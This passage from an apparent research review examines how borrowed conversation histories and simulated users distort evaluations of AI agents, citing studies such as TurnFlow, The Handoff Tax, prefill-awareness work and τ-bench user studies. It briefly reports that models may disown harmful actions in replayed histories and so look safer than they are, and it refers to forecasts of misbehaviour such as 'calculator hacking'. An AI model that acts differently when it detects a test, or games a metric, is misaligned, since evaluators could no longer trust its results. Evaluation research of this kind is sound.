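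With a borrowed history, the model also never has to work from its own mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, earlier errors made later ones more likely, an effect that a borrowed history may miss. An agent that compounds its mistakes could then get the same score as one that notices and repairs them.

Both problems tend to make scores too high. Alkhouli and colleagues didn't measure by how much, which would have required the same models to continue from their own histories.

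### Moving a session from one model to another

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly with *TurnFlow*, whose simulated user gradually changes or enlarges a request. They compared several ways of running the same 200 combinations of model and scenario. Models passed 36.5% in live conversations, 35.0% when they received the user's messages from an earlier session but wrote their own replies, and 32.5% when they received a whole fixed conversation and wrote only the final answer. The last two results are only three and eight cases below the live result, so a tester who wanted only an average could have used any of the three methods.

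Chen and colleagues then looked for scenarios in which one model had passed live and another had failed. They gave one of the two, the target, material from the other's session and checked whether its verdict changed to match:

| Material given to the target | Target had failed, now passes | Target had passed, now fails |
|---|---|---|
| The other model's user messages | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| The other model's whole conversation | 62.5% | 60.4% |

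When a model reused one of its own sessions, its verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases with the user messages and in none with the whole conversation. The percentages in the table are consistent with 48 pairs in each direction, so each would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Even with that margin, they would still be far from the controls.

A borrowed history can change many of a model's verdicts without changing its pass rate, because the changes can cancel out. For example, a model might pass 36 of 100 scenarios when it continues its own conversations. If it is given another model's conversations, and 10 of its failures become passes while 10 of its passes become failures, it still passes 36, although 20 of its verdicts have changed.

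Chen and colleagues selected pairs that disagreed, where a change was most likely, so the figures in the table don't mean that a borrowed history changes half of all verdicts. In the example, over 60% of the disagreeing cases change, but only 20% of all cases do. The experiment doesn't show how often verdicts change when both models passed or both failed.

Choosing targets that failed also means that their verdicts can only stay the same or change to a pass, so any random change counts as evidence of influence. The controls show that regenerating answers from a model's own session rarely changes the verdict, but they don't show whether the important difference is between two models or between two sessions. Suppose a model passes a scenario in half of its live sessions, depending on whether the user states a constraint clearly. Replacing a failed session with one of the model's own successful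 sessions might turn a fail into a pass just as well as using another model's session would. To check this, Chen and colleagues would need to swap sessions between two runs of the same model, one that passed and one that failed.

Much of the effect also appeared when only the user's messages were transferred from one model's session to another's. In a live session, those messages depend on the model's replies, so a model that asks a good question may draw out the fact it needs. The user's answer can then help a model that would never have asked. Replacing the agent's side of a recording with the tested agent's own replies would therefore leave much of the recorded model's influence in place.

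### Editing the agent's own words

Li and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with "Acknowledged" in sessions that had not been selected for disagreement between models. Of the 1,924 sessions with a right-or-wrong result, about 26% changed verdict, but the success rate rose only from 69% to 75%. Here too, most of the changes are invisible in the average because they offset each other, although some of the changes were due to chance.

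Shortening the history does not seem to explain the effect. In 264 sessions, Li and colleagues compared the one-word replacement with one that repeated the word until it was as long as the original reply. The average gains were almost identical, at 6.9 and 6.8 points. Four of the five models scored higher on average when their earlier replies were replaced, while DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 15 points lower.

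When Li and colleagues replaced single replies, about 32% of the replacements helped, 58% made no difference and 11% did harm. A reply's distance from the final question had almost no effect on the result, so a tester can't make a history safe by replacing only the last few turns. When they repeated 60 of the largest effects, only 43 went the same way in all three runs.

This is evidence that a model's earlier replies influence its later behaviour, but weaker evidence about borrowed histories, because "Acknowledged" is unlike anything another capable agent would write. The user's messages also stayed fixed, so nobody could object to a changed reply.

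### Which model wrote the history

The size of the effect depends on the two models. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) paired nine models in every combination. One model wrote every turn except the last, and another wrote the last. The study compared the result with a conversation the second model wrote alone. Each pair completed 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks, one with questions about a passage and one with instructions that accumulate over three turns.

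Of the 72 mixed pairs, 16 differed from the baseline at the 95% level on one benchmark and 18 on the other. Chance alone would produce three or four on each. On the instruction benchmark, the changes ranged from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of 13. GPT-5-nano gained most when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier turns. Some of that gain may be due to Claude's turns, because the score also reflects how well the earlier turns met the constraints.

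Pairs within the GPT-5 family showed almost no change on the passage questions, but on the instructions GPT-5-nano gained 10.6 points when it continued from GPT-5.2's history. A borrowed history can therefore change a model's score even when both models are from the same family.

Khraishi and colleagues found that a simple sum describes most of the pattern:

change for model B after model A = overall average + influence of A + susceptibility of B + remainder

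This explains 70% of the variation on the passage questions and 74% on the instructions. It also shows that giving every agent the same recording can bias a comparison. When a tester compares two agents on A's history, the average and A's influence cancel out, but the difference in susceptibility remains. On the instructions, susceptibility was +7.8 points for GPT-5-nano and −4.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shared history would therefore favour GPT-5-nano over Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 12 points, compared with letting each model write its own.

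These conversations had no tools. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, studied programming agents that switched models partway through a task. The second model received the first one's edited files and either its full history or none of it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switch points:

| Model that finishes the task | Model that began it | Finishing model works alone | With full history | With files only |
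|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.6 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The stronger model did worse when given the weaker model's history, while the weaker model improved with the stronger one's. For GPT-5.6 Sol, removing the history but keeping the files recovered about three quarters of the loss, so most of the harm came from the text of the history. The comparison is flawed, however, because only the model without the history received a note that a previous agent had worked on the task.

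Replaying a weak agent's sessions may therefore make a strong agent look worse than it is, and replaying a strong agent's sessions may make a weak one look better than it is. The effect on a single graded action could be smaller than Ganz and colleagues found, since they let the agents work to the end and ran each task once per condition. Some products let users change models mid-session. To test how an agent will behave after such a change, a tester needs a borrowed history, because the agent will be continuing a session that another model began.

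### Signs that someone else wrote it

A model may also notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text in which a model argued for an option it normally rejects, such as blockbuster games over independent ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on the method, and never wrongly identified unaltered text as foreign. With inserted reasoning, it returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not identify the text as foreign when asked.

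A borrowed history could make an agent look safer than it is. If a recording shows an agent starting to do something harmful, the tested agent may stop because the action doesn't look like its own, even though it would continue a similar action it had started itself. In tests of this kind, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the recorded histories. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues had no genuine examples of the model behaving so badly, so they couldn't check how often it would disown its own misconduct.

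The clues can be accidental. When the researchers reloaded saved GPT-5.2 messages, their test software added hidden formatting tags. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for disowning messages, and removing them substantially changed the results. Testers can catch such faults by comparing the exact input a replay sends to the model with the input from a live session.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that a model that takes over a conversation also drifts towards the previous model's style. Most of the drift faded within one or two turns, but some remained up to turn 12. Letting the tested agent write a few turns before the graded one should therefore reduce the drift, though it won't undo actions already in the record.

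### OpenAI's breakdown of its forecast errors

The best evidence in favour of borrowed histories comes from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who had GPT-5.4 continue conversations recorded with GPT-5.2 to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, they also had it continue its own conversations in the same test setup. This let them separate two sources of error:

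forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ rate on its own conversations) × (rate on its own conversations ÷ real rate)

The first factor measures the effect of the borrowed prefixes, because the model and the setup stay the same. The second measures how the test setup differs from the real product. The two can partly cancel out if one is too high and the other too low.

The largest errors came mainly from the setup. The worst forecast among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, for calculator hacking, was 21 times too low. If the setup had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. If borrowed prefixes contributed a factor of at most 2.5 to the calculator hacking error, the setup must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the cause was software that generated responses differently from the product, and they have since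 corrected it.

An error of 2.5 times could still make a rising rate look as if it were falling, since Williams and colleagues treat a change of 1.5 times between models as large. Besides containing a different model's replies, the GPT-5.4 prefixes come from later conversations, when users may have been asking for different things. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this. Using the most recent recordings might reduce the error as much as using recordings from the right model.

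Simulating further turns brought no improvement, which also suggests that borrowed histories were not the main problem. If they were, letting the new model write more of the conversation should have helped. But the faults in the setup could have hidden a modest gain, and the extra user messages would have introduced errors of their own.

These findings are compatible with the *TurnFlow* transfers. OpenAI estimated rates over hundreds of thousands of responses, where changes in individual verdicts can cancel out, as they did in *TurnFlow*'s averages. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are also successive models in one series, whereas Ganz and colleagues paired models of very different strength. The breakdown covers ChatGPT conversations, whose history is mostly text, while an agent's history also records what it did to files and accounts, so a different early action can change which later actions are possible.

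The evidence therefore supports using recent conversations to forecast how often a closely related chat model will misbehave. It gives much less reason to trust a single verdict, or a ranking of unrelated agents, when another agent produced the history. The size of the error is still unknown for tool-using agents that take over a session at one decision.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

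An experiment to measure it would combine Khraishi and colleagues' pairings with OpenAI's comparison of own and borrowed prefixes, using agents that have working tools. Several agents, some from the same family and some from different companies, would each handle the same tasks live many times. The tester would save the complete state just before a chosen decision, such as the reply to "Where is my refund?" Each agent would then make that decision repeatedly from three kinds of saved session:

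- the session it was already in
- another of its own sessions on the same task
- a session that another agent had produced

Comparing an agent's own sessions with one another would show how much its behaviour varies without borrowing. Only a larger difference with the other agents' sessions would be evidence against replay. The tester would have to include sessions regardless of their verdict, to avoid the selection problem in the *TurnFlow* transfers. The tester would also have to restore the database each time so that tool results matched the history.

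Some comparisons should use sessions with the same database and the same user messages, so that only the agent's wording differs. Others should keep the differences that each agent's actions caused. If the failure rate changes only in the second group, the change is due to the agent's actions rather than its wording. Each run should also continue to the end of the session, to test whether a grade on one action predicts the outcome.

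A tester would need about 1,100 independent runs for each kind of history to distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 25%. That is practical for a common fault such as a wrong lookup. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, the tester would need far more runs, or would have to choose situations in which the fault is more likely.

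## Whether simulated users behave enough like people

In a live simulation, the tested agent writes its own side of the history, but a language model writes the customer's. A real customer in the refund example might type only "refund?" A simulated one might write, "Could you please tell me when the $40 refund for order A will arrive?" That message shows that the shop has already issued a refund, so the agent is less likely to pay again. If simulated customers usually write like this, a live test will miss double refunds that real customers would trigger.

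Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people. The participants, all US residents aged 18 to 80, read the instructions for a task and then played the customer in a conversation with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered all 165 airline and retail tasks, for 495 sessions in total. The same agent then did the same tasks with each of 31 language models playing the customer.

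### An index of resemblance

To compare the models with people, Zhou, Sun and colleagues created the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + Eval + 100 × (1 − ECE)) / 6

D1 to D4 cover the customer's behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives and when, how the customer handles uncertainty and clarification, and how the customer reacts to errors. Each is an average over several measurements. If a measurement has the value M for a simulator and H for people, its score is

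100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, people used polite words in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o used them in 49.0%, which gives a score of about 48. Eval measures how closely a model's ratings of a session match those of the person who took part in it. ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, taken across five levels of task difficulty.

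| Score | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| Information (D2) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.2 |
| Clarification (D3) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 48.9 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 72.7 |
| Success rates, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 91.9 |
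| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **60.3** |

The scores for people come from comparing the groups of participants with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, with an index of 76.0, almost 17 points below people. About two thirds of that gap comes from its writing style and its ratings, and only about 4% comes from success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much lower index, but its success rates matched people's as closely as the groups of participants matched one another. For a tester who cares mainly about success rates, that component is more useful than the overall index.

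More capable models were not reliably better at playing the customer. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. Four models trained to imitate users or write more like people scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

### How simulated customers write

In the study, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode. The participant typed only those, while GPT-4o replied in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the participant took eight, partly because the agent failed to identify the participant at first.

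Some simulators also give too much information at once. UserLM-8B, a model trained to write user messages, included 4.8 identifiers per message, such as those for accounts and orders, compared with 2.6 for people. The agent then doesn't have to work out what is missing or ask for it.

When the agent opened the wrong booking in an airline task, the human participant repeated that it was the wrong one. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for its own confusion and moved on to another request. Across all sessions, GPT-4o suggested a change of plan in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. These percentages come from matching words and phrases in every message, including those that didn't follow an error, so they are only a rough measure of how customers respond to mistakes.

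Prompting a simulated user to act more like a person didn't make it more realistic overall. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small test of one prompt, but it shows that correcting one habit can make others worse.

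### Absolute success rates

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode".

Part of the difference may come from the participants, who were playing a role and could misread or forget their instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) read 45 failed sessions with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users. Some of the human errors are realistic, since customers do misunderstand things. But a customer who wants to return a water bottle won't forget that, whereas a participant following a page of instructions might.

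Seshadri and colleagues recruited roughly 350 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each did four of 18 retail tasks from τ-bench with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and 50.0% of the time with simulated users on the same tasks. The differences were larger at particular levels of difficulty. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

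Chance probably explains some of this pattern. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by the agent's results in five simulated runs, then used the same results as its success rate with simulated users. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some tasks at the 0% level were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on them in new runs even with simulated users. When the researchers reran the tasks with a less polite simulated user, 11 of the 18 changed level. They attribute this to the prompt, but some tasks would probably have changed level anyway.

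The choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score considerably. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks with different simulated users. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) found a wider range with a newer agent, GPT-5.5, on 375 tasks in four domains. The agent's average score ran from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulated users. Leaving out one of them, GPT-5.4-mini, halves that range to 7.6 points. Each task ran only once per simulated user, so chance contributed too. Still, two companies could test the same agent on the same tasks and report success rates several points apart because they chose different simulated users.

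The evidence therefore gives little support for using simulated success rates to predict how often an agent will succeed with real customers. The error varies in sign and size, so subtracting a fixed number of points won't correct it.

### Which users simulations represent worst

An average over all customers can also hide large differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues compared White participants in the US who mostly speak Standard American English with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of sessions with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The gap remained after they controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although the older AAVE group had only 22 participants.

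Only younger adults took part in India, Kenya and Nigeria, so the fairest comparison across countries uses participants aged 18 to 34:

| Group | Average gap from the simulated result, in percentage points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

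The simulated users were least like real users when they stood in for AAVE speakers and Indian participants. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance, but the gap between dialects in the US is too large to be. Because the two US groups differed in race as well as dialect, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the way people wrote.

Telling the simulator where the user comes from does not reliably narrow the gap. When Seshadri and colleagues gave the simulated user a typical first name and a home city, the average gap shrank by 7.9 points for India, grew by 8.6 points for Kenya, and barely changed for Nigeria.

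### Customers' ratings and the automatic reward

After each session, Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task and how well it had done. They compared the answers with τ-bench's automatic reward, which mainly depends on whether the final database matches the expected one. Participants judged 70.6% of the sessions with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall quality were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

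The reward and the survey mostly measure different things, so this doesn't show that the reward is wrong in 70.6% of the sessions it marks as failures. A customer who receives two refunds may be delighted and unaware that the agent made a mistake. An agent can also earn a reward of 1 by correctly refusing a forbidden request, which leaves the customer without what she wanted. Some of τ-bench's tasks are also faulty. A company that cares about customer satisfaction needs to ask about it separately.

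A model's survey answers can't simply stand in for people's. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level question about whether it seemed human. Its answers were also more favorable on whether the customer would use the agent again, but it was slightly less likely than people to mark the task as completed.

### Simulated users with deliberate faults

If simulated users can mislead a test, testers need a way to catch bad ones. To find out how well existing checks do this, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues replayed real work sessions at Arena with normal simulated users and with ones that had a deliberate defect. Their 10 defects fall under three levels of assessment:

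| Level | Question | Deliberate defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of agents | Do simulated users put agents in the same order as a reference ranking? | Favours one agent; stays dissatisfied because the original user had a bad agent |
| Population | As a group, do simulated users behave like real ones? | Approves broken work; stops too early; gives all requirements at the start |
| Single session | Does the simulated user keep the real person's goal, constraints and manner? | Pursues another goal; loses the constraints; writes in another style; switches language; debugs the agent's work |

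They applied four existing sets of checks to these users. The checks from SimulatorArena and *SWE-Together* each caught six defects, those from the VISTA toolkit caught five, and an adapted version of the User-Sim Index caught none. All four missed favouritism towards one agent. An index of average behaviour can easily miss this, because a user who excuses one agent's errors may still write messages of normal length and tone.

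Some checks gave simulated users better scores when they had a defect. VISTA tended to give higher scores to simulated users who approved broken work. In Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own checks, stopping early improved some of the scores, because their normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and cutting them off brought the average closer to that of real people.

The researchers' own checks caught all 10 defects, but the researchers had also chosen the defects. A defect counted as caught if a single score fell reliably, however small the drop. Favouritism, for example, lowered the agreement between rankings by only 0.04. The checks were much weaker at separating individual defective sessions from normal ones. For session-level defects, a threshold that let through 5% of the defective sessions kept only 10% of the normal ones.

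A simulated user can fail even when nobody has deliberately built a defect into it. In one session, a user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent produced two image files, and another gave only prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none led at all three levels. The first three in the table used their own method of building a user profile, with different models playing the user:

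| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Population | Single session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

### Ranking agents without lifelike users

The simulator that ranked agents best in this comparison was not the most lifelike. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) similarly found, using 483 human sessions from the τ-bench study, that the simulators most like people were not always the best at reproducing when and how the agent failed. This supports the main defence of simulated users, that a tester choosing between two agents needs to rank them correctly and can tolerate scores that are too high for both.

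*SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with real ones, using 909 conversations in which people worked with AI assistants on maths tutoring or document creation. Simulators given a profile of the user's background and writing style rated the assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.7 on both tasks (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The assistants did not make changes to accounts in these tasks, so errors such as issuing a second refund could not occur.

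Zhou, Hsu and colleagues measured agreement for nine agents by Kendall's τ, which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name. It compares each pair of agents:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents make 36 pairs. SimulatorArena's simulator scored 0.67, meaning it put 30 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. The most lifelike simulator at the population level, based on Claude Sonnet 5, scored 0.44, with 26 pairs in the right order and 10 in the wrong one. These figures may be too high, because the same language model labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users.

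Chen and colleagues tested whether the order of models in *TurnFlow* depended on the model that played the user. They used three simulator models on 100 scenarios:

| Model playing the user | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 36% | 33% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44% | 34% | 33% | 29% |

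Pass rates changed little between simulators, the models' ranking stayed the same, and the simulators didn't favour models from their own company. But GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by four points with the first simulator and by one with the last.

GPT-5.4-mini had little effect in the *TurnFlow* experiment, although it gave GPT-5.5 by far the lowest scores in Jain and Sandhu's. This is probably because *TurnFlow* uses fixed rules to choose the user's next move, whereas in τ-bench the model playing the customer chooses what to reveal and when to stop. The *TurnFlow* result is therefore good evidence about simulators with such rules, but weak evidence about those that leave these choices to the model. The *TurnFlow* experiment also compared simulators only with one another, so a fault shared by all three could lead them to produce the same wrong ranking.

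Jain and Sandhu's sessions illustrate such a fault. They found that the simulated user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the sessions that the agent completed successfully. Most often, it gave information before the agent had asked for it. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average. But in successful sessions, it saved the agent about one tool call and a quarter of a question, so the agent got full credit for less work.

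Suppose one agent asks for missing details and another guesses them. With a simulated customer who volunteers everything, both may pass 80% of their tasks. If real customers leave something out in half of the sessions and the second agent then fails half the time, its pass rate with real customers might be closer to 60%. Simulated tests are most likely to misrank agents that differ in a skill the simulated users don't require.

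Nobody has yet shown how often this happens with customer-service agents. Both studies that had people play the user in τ-bench tested a single agent, so they don't show whether people would have ranked several agents differently. Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### Building difficult customers

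A simulated user doesn't have to be typical to reveal faults. If a shop's agent pays twice after a message that a customer could plausibly send, the shop has learned something useful, however rare that message is. But ordinary simulators give cooperative replies, which seldom create difficult situations for an agent.

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, built users who are difficult in four ways:

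- They ask for something the agent's tools can't do, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option.
- They wander off the subject and complain if the agent ignores their small talk.
- They get angry when the agent fails or takes too long, and stay cynical for the rest of the session.
- They send very short messages such as "Book train, 2", or press send halfway through a sentence.

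Each user still has a goal to communicate. A separate model tracks which facts the user has given and makes sure the user gives the rest before the session ends. Shim and colleagues rerun any session in which the agent never received an essential fact, so a failure can't be due to missing information.

Small talk lowered success the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users across five agents and two benchmarks. On τ-bench, GPT-4.1-mini completed 45.5% of tasks with cooperative users, 39.5% with talkative ones, and 33.8% with users who were both talkative and impatient. Agents had at most 30 steps per session, and some failed because they used them up on apologies or conversation. The five agents ranked in the same order with every type of user, though their success rates were mostly far apart to begin with.

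Describing the behaviour in a prompt worked less well than adding Shim and colleagues' extra modules. On a benchmark of travel and restaurant bookings, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 92.4% of the time when a prompt alone told the simulated user to be impatient and send incomplete messages, and 80.1% of the time when the modules were added. Human reviewers found the users with modules more realistic in about 70% of comparisons. But the tester decides how often these users are difficult, so the lower success rates don't predict success with real users any better than the higher ones.

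Nakash and colleagues likewise found failures in more tasks when they replaced a user's likely reply with an unusual one. Some failures will still be false alarms. In one of Jain and Sandhu's phone-support sessions, the simulated customer said she was turning off airplane mode but never called the function that does it. An agent that believes her may then look for the wrong fault.

Simulated users can also expose too many errors of one kind and too few of another. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent left out or misstated required information in 31.4% of simulated sessions, compared with 12.2% to 23.6% across their human groups. It took unnecessary actions in 5.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 7.6% to 13.3% of those with people. A second refund is an unnecessary action, so the shop's tester should include simulated customers who write as briefly and ambiguously as real ones,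 and shouldn't treat error-free sessions with polite ones as evidence that the fault is gone.
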